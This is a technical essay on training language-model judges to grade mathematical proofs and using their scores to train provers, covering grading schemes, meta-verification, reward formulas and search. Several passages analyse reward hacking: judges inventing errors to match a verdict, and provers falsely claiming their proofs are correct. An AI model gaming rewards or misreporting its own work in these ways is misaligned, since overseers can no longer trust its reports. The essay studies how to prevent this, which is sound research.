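The deductions come next. One caps the total at 5 if the solver proves that the sequence is bounded but mentions neither the pigeonhole principle (the argument about more terms than values) nor the finite number of values. The final mark is therefore 5. Another deduction subtracts a point for relying on d(m) ≤ √m for every m. This bound fails for some small numbers, such as 12, which has six divisors, but it holds for all sufficiently large ones, so a solver could repair the argument.

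The zero-credit items cover claims that look like progress. For example, a solver earns nothing for writing only "d(m) < m for m > 2, so the sequence is bounded and therefore periodic." The inequality is true, but it only shows that aₙ₊₁ < aₙ + c, which allows the terms to keep growing.

The scheme leaves the judge fewer decisions, but still some. If the solver had written "the sequence is bounded, so a value repeats," one judge might accept that as a reference to finitely many values and another might apply the cap. Judges can also apply a scheme badly. Ma and colleagues found cases where judges denied a solution several checkpoints for a single error and then applied a deduction for it too, so a partly correct proof got no marks.

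Checklists of this kind also work as rewards outside mathematics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used them for medical and scientific questions. If criterion j has weight w_j, and b_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is Σ w_j b_j / Σ w_j. An automatic checker is the special case with one criterion, "the final answer matches." In another version, the judge sees the whole checklist and gives a single rating. A small model trained with that version scored 35.9% on a set of medical conversations, compared with 23.9% for a model trained on ratings without a checklist. A plain weighted sum is a poor fit for proofs, because a proof that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria earns 0.9 even if the tenth was essential. The caps in proof schemes address this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that even a stronger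 judge does not prevent reward hacking when the checklist omits important kinds of failure.

### Which designs agree with experts

Ma and colleagues compared judge designs on ProofBench, their collection of 435 proofs by three language models for 145 contest problems. Experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7, and two experts grading the same proof were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Six language models then graded the proofs with four different sets of material. The table gives the average distance, in points, between the judge's grade and the experts' grade.

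| Judge | Scheme and reference | Scheme only | Reference only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| GPT-4o | 2.20 | 1.83 | 2.37 | 3.00 |

The scheme accounts for most of the improvement. Adding a reference solution helped only o3, and the margins of error for that result overlap. The reference solution may add so little because the schemes already summarize it. Qu and colleagues found that a reference solution made their judge slightly worse. They measure error after subtracting the average mark for each problem, as GRPO does, so a judge that gives every proof one point too many has no error by this measure.

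Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters much more than the material it is given. Their figures support this only weakly, since four of the other five models did better with a scheme than o3 did without any such material. The models are also old, so the sizes of the errors are less informative than the differences between designs.

Without extra material, the o3 judge mostly erred by scoring proofs too high. It overrated proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. It graded one proof of a Putnam problem as "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points. With the scheme and the reference, it found that a key inequality fails in some cases and gave the same proof 1 point. Overrating weak proofs is bad for training because most attempts at hard problems are weak.

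The benefit of a grading scheme is partly an artifact of the experiment, because the judges used the same schemes as the human graders. When Ma and colleagues had Gemini write new schemes with the same instructions, o3's average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16. This was still lower than its error of 1.33 with the reference alone, so a scheme seems to help even when the human graders used a different one.

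More elaborate procedures gave mixed results. Taking the median of five o3 judgments reduced the average error from 0.98 to 0.93. Having the judge list errors in one pass and give a mark in a second helped o4-mini but made o3 worse. Instructions to follow the scheme strictly helped o4-mini and Gemini but not o3, which did best when it was free to credit other methods.

It is less clear whether partial marks are better than a yes or no. Ma and colleagues had judges choose one of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Their best judge's choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a yes-or-no judge and 4.62 for a perfect choice. Mahdavi and colleagues repeated the test with other models, averaging 32 judgments per proof. They found that the seven-point scale was not consistently better for picking correct proofs, but was better for picking the best of the wrong ones. More than half of the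 29 problems had no correct proof to pick, so this could explain much of the gap that Ma and colleagues found. Distinguishing between wrong proofs is still useful in GRPO, where a group of wrong proofs gives no signal unless their marks differ.

### How much the prompt matters

Mahdavi and colleagues also gave the same judges three different sets of instructions, or prompts. The first was a general request to check every step and report any error. The second, from *The Open Proof Corpus*, listed what to penalize but allowed small mistakes, so a proof worth 5 points out of 7 could pass. The third, from a system built for the 2025 IMO, required the judge to accept a solution only if every step was rigorously justified, quote each problem it found, and not fill in any gaps.

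The test used 204 proofs from recent contests, few of them correct, and took the majority verdict of five judgments on each. With the general prompt, the open model Qwen3-30B accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs (its recall), but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct (its precision). The second prompt raised precision only to 23%. The strict prompt raised it to 58% but lowered recall to 87%. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, switching from the general prompt to the strict one raised precision from 42% to 94% but lowered recall from 95% to 45%. As a source of rewards, Qwen3-30B with the general prompt would mostly reinforce wrong proofs, while GPT-OSS-120B with the strict prompt would reject more than half of the correct ones.

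Adding a grading scheme had a less consistent effect. On ProofBench, it raised Qwen's precision with the second prompt from 39% to 61% and lowered recall slightly. On the 204 contest proofs, precision hardly changed. A scheme may matter less when the judge gives a verdict instead of dividing up seven points.

A stricter prompt doesn't necessarily make a judge better at mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues also tested the prompts on solutions to hard problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions had the right answer, so accepting solutions at random would give a precision of 50%. With the strict prompt, Qwen accepted only 16% of the solutions with right answers, down from 75%, while its precision rose only from 58% to 65%. Some of those rejections may have been justified, since a right answer can come from a bad argument. But if the judge had become much better at finding real errors,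 its precision should have risen much more.

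## Training a judge to find real errors

A stricter prompt mostly changes how readily a judge rejects proofs. To make a judge better at finding errors, developers train it on proofs whose quality they already know. They use the same kind of reinforcement learning that trains a prover, but reward the judge's analyses. The hard part is choosing a reward that the judge can't get by guessing the right verdict. Shao and colleagues describe their approach to this problem in training the judge for DeepSeekMath-V2.

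### Scores from experts

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics, favoring olympiad-level ones that explicitly ask for a proof. An existing DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its drafts tended to be short and full of mistakes, so the researchers had the model revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0, on the scale described earlier.

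During training, the judge summarizes the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score. A program checks the format first, and an analysis without the required phrases earns nothing. Otherwise the reward depends on the distance between the judge's score s′ and the expert's score s:

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

If the expert gave a proof 0, the judge earns 1 for a score of 0, 0.5 for a score of 0.5 and nothing for a score of 1, so larger mistakes reduce the reward more. The formula also rewards hedging when the judge is unsure. Suppose that, by the judge's estimate, a proof has a 40% chance of deserving 0, a 20% chance of deserving 0.5 and a 40% chance of deserving 1. A score of 0.5 earns 0.6 on average, while 0 and 1 each earn 0.5, even though 0.5 is the least likely to be right.

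Shao and colleagues were more worried that a judge could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by guessing the right score and making up the reason. The earlier attempt that checks the sum of odd numbers in three cases and adds that "the pattern continues" deserves a 0. One analysis might explain that three cases don't prove the general claim, while another might falsely state that 1 + 3 + 5 equals 8. Both would earn the full reward if they ended with a score of 0.

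### Checking whether the errors exist

Their remedy was meta-verification, which means checking whether the errors in an analysis really exist and whether they justify its score. Experts graded a set of the judge's analyses on this basis, again as 0, 0.5 or 1. Shao and colleagues used the grades to train a second judge, the meta-verifier, with the same reward formula. They then trained the first judge with a product of three rewards:

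R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Here R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the rewards are multiplied, a correct score can't make up for an invented error. Suppose the judge writes eight analyses of the three-case attempt, all in the right format. The table shows how GRPO would treat them with and without R_meta.

| Analysis | Number | Reward without R_meta | Advantage | Reward with R_meta | Advantage |
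|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the real gap, scores 0 | 3 | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Invents an error, scores 0 | 3 | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Accepts the proof, scores 1 | 2 | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.77 |

Training makes the invented errors more likely without meta-verification and less likely with it. However, the table also shows that meta-verification weakens the push against accepting the flawed proof, because accepting it becomes no worse than rejecting it for a false reason.

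On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The same meta-verifier supplied the reward and measured this improvement, so part of the gain could come from analyses that it rates higher but that are no more accurate. The unchanged accuracy of the scores suggests that meta-verification improved the judge's reasons more than its verdicts, which is plausible because meta-verification checks the errors a judge reports and helps little with those it overlooks.

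### Labeling new proofs without experts

As a prover improves, its mistakes become subtler, so a judge needs new training examples, and experts need more time to score them. Shao and colleagues first sped up the scoring by giving experts several machine-written analyses of each proof, then replaced the experts with a fixed procedure.

The judge writes n independent analyses of a proof. Each analysis that reports a problem goes through m meta-verifications and counts as valid if most of them confirm it. If at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis that reports a problem is valid, the label is 1. Otherwise, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

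Suppose n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2. Two analyses give a proof 0, one gives it 0.5 and five give it 1. If meta-verification confirms both analyses that gave 0, the label is 0, even though most analyses found nothing wrong. If it confirms only one of them, the proof gets no automatic label. If it confirms none of the three analyses that gave less than 1, the label is 1.

These labels completely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts in quality checks, but they don't give an agreement rate.

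One of the procedure's two assumptions is that repeated judging finds more errors. If a single analysis has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of 16 independent analyses will find it 97% of the time. But if the chance is only 1%, all 16 will miss it 85% of the time, and the flawed proof will probably get a label of 1.

The other assumption is that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, using the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 94 solutions to research-level problems. They measured how well the model's votes separated correct solutions from incorrect ones, and real errors from false reports, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged single proposed errors. The comparison isn't entirely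 fair, because people had labeled the solutions, while a stronger model decided which proposed errors were real. Some proposed errors may also have been so obviously wrong that they were easy to reject. Still, the gap is large and supports the assumption.

### Rewarding the error and the verdict

The Chinese company MiniMax also wanted to avoid training a judge on verdicts alone. MiniMax's *MaxProof*, a 2026 account of how it trained its M3 model for proofs, warns that a judge rewarded only for choosing the right label may learn to classify proofs by their surface features. MiniMax's judge lists the errors in a proof and then chooses one of four verdicts: no errors, minor gaps, has errors or fundamentally wrong. Its reward is

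R = 0.7 × R_error + 0.3 × R_verdict,

where R_error measures how well the listed errors match the known ones. The known errors and verdicts come from models too. When MiniMax trained its prover, several judges had graded each proof, and the harshest of their assessments became the answer key for the new judge. MiniMax also balanced the four verdicts in the training data, because a judge could otherwise do well by favoring the common ones.

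A judge that guesses the verdict and invents the error earns at most 0.3, but under GRPO even this small reward can have a large effect. Suppose none of eight analyses finds the real error in a proof, but six reach the right verdict by inventing one. Those six earn 0.3 and the other two earn 0. GRPO ignores the scale of the rewards, so the six get an advantage of +0.58, just as if they had earned 1. With DeepSeek's product, all eight analyses of a fatally flawed proof would earn 0, and the proof would contribute no update. MiniMax may have used another algorithm for its judge, but any method that rescales rewards within a group has this problem. It matters most on hard proofs, where the judge rarely finds the real error.

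Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, directly compared rewarding a judge for its verdict alone with rewarding it for its reasons as well. They selected difficult university-level proofs by running a model repeatedly and keeping those on which its verdicts varied. Experts wrote about 2,000 assessments, marking the first fatal error in each flawed proof and any repairable slips before it. Stopping at the first slip could have missed the fatal error, since a proof can contain a harmless sign error in one step and a fatal gap four steps later.

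Their meta-verifier has an easier task than DeepSeek's because it only has to compare the judge's analysis with an expert's assessment. It agreed with people 96.7% of the time. The judge's reward is 1 for a full match, 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing smaller ones, 0.5 for a correct rejection with poor reasons, and 0 for a wrong verdict. This reward has the same loophole as MiniMax's when no analysis finds the real error. Judges commonly reject flawed proofs for bad reasons. Across eleven existing models, requiring a sound reason as well as a rejection lowered the share of flawed proofs caught by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

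The table shows the results on 94 held-out proofs. From the third row on, each row adds one change to the row above.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 48.4% |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 65.5% | 32.7% |
| Rewarded for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 27.9% |
| With more expert assessments | 56.8% | 20.2% |
| With added correct proofs | 81.4% | 23.0% |
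| Accepting only if eight judgments agree | 79.4% | 15.0% |

Rewarding the reasons lowered the false-positive rate by 4.8 points, or fewer than five of the 94 proofs. This is weak evidence for MiniMax's argument. The mix of training examples had a bigger effect. Most of the difficult proofs that experts had assessed were wrong, so the judge learned to reject too many proofs. To correct this, Kong and colleagues had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions and had stronger models check the results. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs raised the share of valid proofs the judge accepted from 56.8% to 81.4%, but also led to a few more false positives.

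The final judge did better than GPT-5.5, which accepted 20% of the invalid proofs and only 63.2% of the valid ones. But the comparison favors the trained judge, because Kong and colleagues trained it on other proofs of the benchmark problems. It may do worse on problems it has never seen.

### Step labels from Lean

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) takes its labels from a proof assistant instead. A Claude model writes a proof in prose, pairing each sentence with a matching step in Lean. It gets no feedback from Lean while writing, so its mistakes stay in the proof. Lean then checks the formal steps in order. Every sentence before the first failed step gets the label "correct," and that step's sentence and all later ones get the label "incorrect."

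A Lean step can also fail when the mathematics is sound, for example because the model used the wrong command. A second model therefore uses the error message to determine whether the fault is in the mathematics or the formal code. It may repair a syntax error once. This process produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labeled steps, without any human labels. The judge trained on them takes only the prose as input, so Lean is needed only to create the data.

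The reward is 0.7 × R_step plus 0.3 for a correct overall verdict. For a flawed proof, R_step is the share of correct steps that the judge marks correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it marks incorrect. For example, if the last two steps of a six-step proof are wrong, a judge that flags only the sixth gets an R_step of 1 × ½ = 0.5 and a total reward of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. A judge that flags all six marks none of the correct steps correct, so its R_step is zero and it gets only the 0.3 for the verdict. This reward trains a judge to find where a proof fails, but the judge could still flag the right step for the wrong reason.

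Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared their Lean labels with PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human-written step labels for short solutions. They trained the same small model, with 4 billion parameters, on each set for the same number of updates. On 200 held-out proofs, the untrained model labeled every step correctly in 48.2% of cases. Training on PRM800K raised this to 60.3%, and training on the Lean labels raised it to 74.7%. The held-out proofs came from the same process as the Lean data, which favors the judge trained on that data. But that judge also scored higher on three of four outside tests, including one with human grades for olympiad proofs. On the fourth, ProcessBench, it scored 74.9, while the PRM800K judge scored 83.0. ProcessBench uses short solutions like those in PRM800K, and a missing justification counts as an error only if it makes the solution invalid.

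Many of the Lean labels that mark a step as incorrect are mistaken. In a blind check, Claude Opus 5 read 30 flagged steps from each of the two most common classes of mathematical error and judged 13 of the 30 in each class to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think that most of these were correct steps whose Lean version had failed for formal reasons. Only one of 52 labels of correct proofs was disputed. Lean's acceptances therefore yield much more reliable labels than its rejections, because a model still has to interpret each failure. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from Lean, because it didn't include a judge trained on the same proofs with labels from a language model.

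A judge could also have done well by recognizing the type of problem instead of checking the proof, because one collection of theorems supplied 93% of the flawed proofs and another supplied 75% of the correct ones. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating examples until each collection had equal numbers of correct and flawed proofs.

### Labels from unanimous models

*ProofVerifier*, from Peking University, uses agreement among models to filter its data. Four models wrote the proofs. Some were new attempts, some were rewordings of reference solutions, and others filled in key steps that the developers had removed from a correct proof. Filling in these steps tended to produce subtle gaps. Three models then gave each proof five verdicts in total, and the proof stayed in the data only if all five agreed.

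The developers divided the proofs into groups by problem source, writing method and model. Over three rounds, people checked samples from the groups, and the developers compared their verdicts with the unanimous ones. The required agreement rose from 75% in the first round to 90% in the last, and the developers discarded any group that failed a round. Of 30 groups, 18 passed, with average agreement of 94.3%. The final set had 20,904 examples: 15,076 from this process, 4,339 from human sources and 1,489 deliberately worthless proofs. The checks took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 for labeling everything by hand.

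The reward depended only on whether the judge's final verdict was right, and training failed in opposite ways under GRPO and DAPO. GRPO gives every analysis the same total weight and spreads it over the tokens. If one analysis has 200 tokens and another has 1,800, each token in the short one counts nine times as much. Early in training, the judges tended to accept proofs in a few lines, while rejections took longer because they had to explain the flaw. Short acceptances that happened to be right were therefore strongly reinforced, and the analyses shrank until they were nearly empty. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, weights every token equally, so the 1,800-token analysis gets 90% of the total weight. Under DAPO, the analyses became longer and more repetitive.

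The developers mixed the two rules, with a weight of 0.6 on GRPO's and 0.4 on DAPO's. In the example, the short analysis gets 34% of the total and the long one 66%. This kept the length stable for all three model sizes they trained.

They also added a fluency filter. An analysis full of repeated text and broken sentences can still end with the right verdict, and rewarding it makes such text more common. In the runs that broke down, severe damage often followed within 5 to 10 training steps of the first appearance of such text. A separate model now checks each analysis for repetition, irrelevant insertions and unsupported verdicts, and any analysis it flags gets no reward. In one sampled period, it flagged 0.6% to 2.0% of analyses. The filter does not check the mathematics, so a fluent analysis with an invented error can still get full reward.

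Accuracy rose on all three test sets, two of which came from other research groups.

| Size of judge | Own test set | Open Proof Corpus | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 71.6% → 76.8% | 70.8% → 75.7% | 59.3% → 67.5% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% → 79.0% | 69.4% → 77.4% | 59.8% → 68.5% |
| 32 billion | 72.5% → 82.4% | 70.2% → 81.3% | 56.9% → 69.4% |

These figures don't show how often the judge accepts wrong proofs, which matters because a prover trained with it would be rewarded for them. The developers' own test set has 141 correct proofs and 97 wrong ones, and they report how often the smallest judge caught each type of error. Those rates imply that it accepted about 56% of the wrong proofs before training and 43% afterwards, while it accepted about 90% of the correct ones both times.

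Variety in the training data seems to have been important. When trained only on data from the less varied writing methods, the smallest judge reached 69.9% accuracy, lower than before training. That version also had less than a third of the data, which may explain part of the drop.

### What labels from models can teach

A judge trained on a model's labels can become more accurate than that model, because labels based on five unanimous verdicts are more reliable than a single verdict. Training can teach the judge to reach in one attempt what previously took several. On *ProofVerifier*'s own test set, the largest trained judge scored 82.4%, while two of the three models that had labeled its data scored about 75%. However, one of those two models still did slightly better than the trained judge on the Open Proof Corpus.

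A labeling model can also use information that the judge won't have. Nie and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to decide, without a reference solution, whether a proposed error is real. The labels came from a copy of the same model without this training, which was given the reference solution. An error in a flawed proof counted as real only if at least three of the copy's five votes confirmed it. If a proof was known to be correct, every proposed error counted as a false alarm. The team compared systems at a setting that rejected at most 5% of valid solutions. Training raised the share of invalid Putnam solutions that the system caught from 70.4% to 89.6%. Without the vote, when every error proposed for a flawed proof counted as real, the figure was 84.8%. On research-level problems, training raised the share much less, from 58.0% to 62.3%.

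Nie and colleagues also rechecked the human labels of Hard2Verify, a benchmark that experts had annotated step by step. They found that five of the 42 solutions labeled valid were invalid, and a human expert confirmed the label changes.

Keeping only the labels that models agree on removes the cases that divide them, which are often the ones a judge most needs to learn. Agreement also can't reveal an error that all the models miss, as may have happened with the Nemotron proofs at the 2026 IMO. If DeepSeek's procedure gave such a proof a label of 1, a judge that later found the fatal flaw and scored the proof 0 would receive a reward of 1 − |0 − 1| = 0. Training would discourage the judge from finding a real error, and further rounds of automatic labeling could reinforce the mistake. To correct it, developers need labels from a source that doesn't miss the same error, such as a human expert.

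## Training a prover on a judge's scores

Once developers trust a judge enough, they can use it in place of the answer checker. The rest of the training loop stays the same. The prover writes several proofs of each problem in a batch, the judge scores them, and GRPO or a similar algorithm updates the prover before the next batch. Moshkov and colleagues, who trained the Nemotron prover, used batches of 128 problems with 16 attempts at each, so their judge graded 2,048 proofs per batch. The judge ran on only 16 of their 272 machines, while 128 generated proofs and 128 updated the model.

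A group of proofs with identical scores gives the prover nothing to learn from, so developers look for problems that the prover solves only some of the time. Moshkov and colleagues kept 9,597 problems that their starting model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts, as judged by a DeepSeek model. For QED-Nano, Qu and colleagues had the starting model attempt each problem 128 times, then removed the problems on which it averaged at least 70% or never succeeded. The judge therefore affects the choice of problems as well as the rewards. If it wrongly accepts one of four bad proofs, a problem that the model can't solve will pass Moshkov and colleagues' filter.

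A judge can stay the same throughout training, as in QED-Nano, or improve along with the prover. In each round of training for DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues trained the judge first, then used it as the starting point for the prover. From the second round on, the judge started from a model fine-tuned to both write and grade proofs. The final prover can therefore also grade proofs, and DeepSeek used this ability when searching for solutions to hard problems.

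### A reward for admitting mistakes

Shao and colleagues noticed that when they asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate judge could easily find flaws. The prover could fix flaws that the judge pointed out, but it did not examine its own work as strictly as the judge did. The researchers therefore made self-assessment part of the task. The prover writes a proof, then an analysis of it, then a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its instructions include the judge's grading criteria and tell it to fix every problem it can and report the rest.

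Let s be the judge's score for the proof, s′ the prover's own score, and m the grade that meta-verification gives the prover's analysis. If the format is right, the reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × m × (1 − |s′ − s|).

The table shows the rewards when the analysis itself is sound, so that m is 1.

| Judge's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
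| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover earns 0.24 for a wrong proof if it admits the proof is wrong, and nothing if it claims the proof is correct. If it gives the right score but invents the reason, m drops to 0 and the prover loses the 0.24.

The weights also determine how confident the prover should be before it claims success. Suppose it has a proof that it can't improve, and the judge will accept it with probability p and otherwise give it 0. Claiming that the proof is correct earns p on average. Calling it wrong earns 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p), which is more when p is below 0.5. So the prover should claim success only when the judge is more likely than not to accept the proof. It gains nothing by deliberately writing a bad proof and admitting it, because any honest attempt earns at least the same 0.24 on average.

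The self-assessment has a small weight, but GRPO can greatly increase its effect. Suppose all eight proofs of a hard problem are wrong, and the prover correctly assesses two of them as wrong. The rewards are 0.24 for those two and 0 for the other six, which gives the two an advantage of +1.73, the same as two correct proofs would get alongside six wrong ones under a plain reward. On problems that are too hard for the prover, this reward trains it to recognize failure and does little to teach it how to prove the theorem.

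The formula encourages honesty only when the judge is right, because it compares the prover's assessment with the judge's score. If the judge accepts a flawed proof, a prover that correctly points out the flaw earns 0.76, while one that claims success earns up to 1.

### Three other recipes

QED-Nano, published in April 2026, was an attempt to cheaply train a strong prover with only 4 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a grading scheme for each of about 5,000 problems, and the open model GPT-OSS-20B used those schemes to grade the proofs from 0 to 7. Qu and colleagues chose this small judge after comparing it with a model six times as large. Its grades differed from the reference grades, which came from Gemini, by 1.19 points on average, compared with 1.16 for the larger model. The test therefore shows only that the two judges were about equally close to Gemini's grades.

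Before reinforcement learning, Qu and colleagues trained QED-Nano to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. Training on 4,300 correct proofs, one per problem, worked better than training on 7,500 that included wrong proofs and several proofs of the same problem. Imitation also made the model write far too much. No example was longer than 45,000 tokens, but the model often wrote hundreds of thousands, especially when it was failing, and repeated itself until it ran out of space. Early in reinforcement learning, about 60% of its attempts exceeded the length limit, but further training made them shorter.

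Qu and colleagues also trained QED-Nano to work in stages. After each stage, another model summarizes the progress so far, and the prover continues from the problem and the summary. This training was no better than ordinary training on a single stage, but the prover improved more over several stages. The method therefore mainly taught it to build on earlier work.

MiniMax used outside frontier models as judges for its M3 model because its own models weren't yet good enough at checking proofs. Several judges with different settings scored each proof anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest score became the reward. MiniMax adopted this precaution after an earlier run with a single judge went wrong. It says the heavy checking noticeably slowed training.

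A continuous score lets the training program distinguish between two imperfect proofs, but it can also turn noise into a strong signal. Suppose seven of eight proofs score 0.60 and one scores 0.62. GRPO-style rescaling of rewards would give the last proof an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct proof would get among seven wrong ones, though the 0.02 difference could easily be chance. MiniMax therefore discards any group whose rewards are too close together. This also removes some real differences in quality, but these would be small.

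MiniMax balanced its problems by branch of mathematics and by solving technique so that a few common tricks would not dominate. It also had the prover use the judges' lists of errors to write several corrected versions of each failed proof. MiniMax kept the versions that the judges rated as having no errors or only minor gaps, and trained the prover to imitate them. The resulting repair model, the original prover and a separately trained judge all contributed to the final M3.

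Nvidia's Nemotron recipe, published in September 2026, follows DeepSeek's reward but drops the self-assessment. It gives the proof a weight of 1 and honesty a weight of 0, so a wrong proof earns nothing even if the prover labels it wrong. Moshkov and colleagues don't compare the two rewards, so it is unclear whether the change helped or hurt their prover. Self-assessment was less necessary in their system because a panel of judges checks every proof when the system answers a problem.

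### How the judge guides search

A trained prover can attempt a problem many times before it gives an answer. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 64 attempts will be correct 96% of the time. The judge then has to find a correct proof among about 60 wrong ones. The prover can also use the judge's criticism to fix errors in its proofs.

In the simplest version that Shao and colleagues tried, the prover receives its previous proof and self-assessment, writes an improved proof, and repeats this until it gives itself a perfect score or has made eight attempts. A prover that always gave itself a perfect score would stop after its first attempt.

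For the hardest problems they used a much larger search:

1. The prover writes 64 proofs, and the same model, now acting as judge, writes 64 analyses of each.
2. The program keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, favoring those that report a problem.
3. For each of the 512 pairs, the prover reads the proof and the criticism and writes a new version, which joins the pool.
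4. The cycle repeats up to 16 times, or until a proof passes all 64 of its checks.

One problem can therefore require more than 8,000 proofs.

MiniMax's search starts with 32 proofs and develops four of them in each round. For each of the four, the model writes one version that repairs the existing argument and another that starts again in a new direction. Doing both reduces the risk of polishing a proof whose basic idea is wrong or ruining one that is nearly right. The search stops early only if at least two proofs pass all their checks, since a single perfect score might be a mistake. A knockout tournament then picks the answer, though it sometimes misses the best proof in the pool. MiniMax reports that one of its most useful changes was to make the judge separate what a proof states from what the judge has worked out for itself. Without this instruction, a judge can fill in a missing step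 and then give the proof credit for it.

A false positive from the judge can end a search with a wrong proof, while a false negative usually just delays the search, because the rejected proof stays in the pool and can still be improved. Moshkov and colleagues therefore accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks.

Discarding weak drafts too early can also lose correct proofs, because a judge's early scores can be a poor guide to which drafts are worth repairing. Moshkov and colleagues tested a search that used less compute, making three quick judgments of each first-round proof and keeping only the 32 best, on problems that the normal search had solved in later rounds. On 44% of these problems, the reduced search would have discarded the draft that led to the accepted proof. Experts graded 14 of the accepted proofs that would have been lost this way and found 13 fully correct.

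It is less clear how much of the benefit of search comes from the judge's criticism. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, QED-Nano scored 40.0% with a single attempt, 54.0% with DeepSeek's style of search, and 56.9% with a method called RSA, in which the prover repeatedly reads a few of its earlier proofs and writes a new one. RSA needs a judge only at the end, for a tournament between the last proofs. It used about 27% more text than DeepSeek's method, and the difference between the two methods' scores is small compared with the margin of error. Still, the result suggests that a prover can get much of the benefit of search from rereading its own attempts.

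A search also favors what its judge scores highly, even when that doesn't suit the task. On problems with a final answer, DeepSeek's method lowered QED-Nano's score from 66.3% to 58.3%. Qu and colleagues explain that the method rejects correct answers that have informal arguments and replaces them with answers that look more rigorous but are more often wrong. The same method raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on these problems, so the effect depends on the model.

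### Contest results and who graded them

With its large search, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues had mathematical experts grade the proofs, rather than the contests' official graders. The experts' grades are still much better evidence than the test of single attempts, in which DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics tested, on a set of 91 problems. DeepSeek's own final judge graded that test, which may have favored DeepSeekMath-V2 because the prover was trained on scores from versions of the same judge.

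MiniMax's M3 also reached the gold-medal threshold on the 2025 IMO problems. According to a summary on the website Engineer's Codex, it scored 35 out of 42 on them with search and 27 without. On the 2026 USAMO problems, it scored 36 with search and 26 without. Search therefore added eight to ten points after training had finished.

Nemotron's result at the 2026 IMO has the most independent grading, since the contest's official graders scored it. Moshkov and colleagues entered a system that combined three models: the original Nemotron 3 Ultra, a version trained by imitation and a version trained by reinforcement learning. Together the models wrote 384 proofs of each problem in the first round, using eight sets of instructions to encourage varied approaches. When a search ended with several candidate proofs, the system judged each one 48 more times on the IMO's seven-point scale and submitted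 the one with the highest average.

The system earned full marks on every problem except the two whose proofs its judges had overrated. Its total of 30 was one point above the gold-medal cutoff and well below the perfect score that another AI system achieved that year. It had found all six submitted proofs within 100 minutes and made no further progress before the deadline. Moshkov and colleagues let the search continue, and after almost eight and a half hours it produced a better proof of Problem 6. Independent mathematicians gave this proof 4 points, although they didn't have the official marking scheme.

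### Separating training from search

All these contest scores combine the effects of training and search, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Qu and colleagues report separate scores for each stage of QED-Nano. The table shows the percentage of available points on two sets of proof problems and the percentage of correct answers on IMO-AnswerBench, whose problems have final answers. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs.

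| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With RSA search | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |

On IMO-ProofBench, imitation added 19.1 points and search added 16.9, while reinforcement learning added only 0.5, well within the margin of error. On ProofBench, reinforcement learning added 11.6 points, almost as much as imitation. Readers who saw only one benchmark would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether training on the judge's scores was worthwhile, depending on which one they saw.

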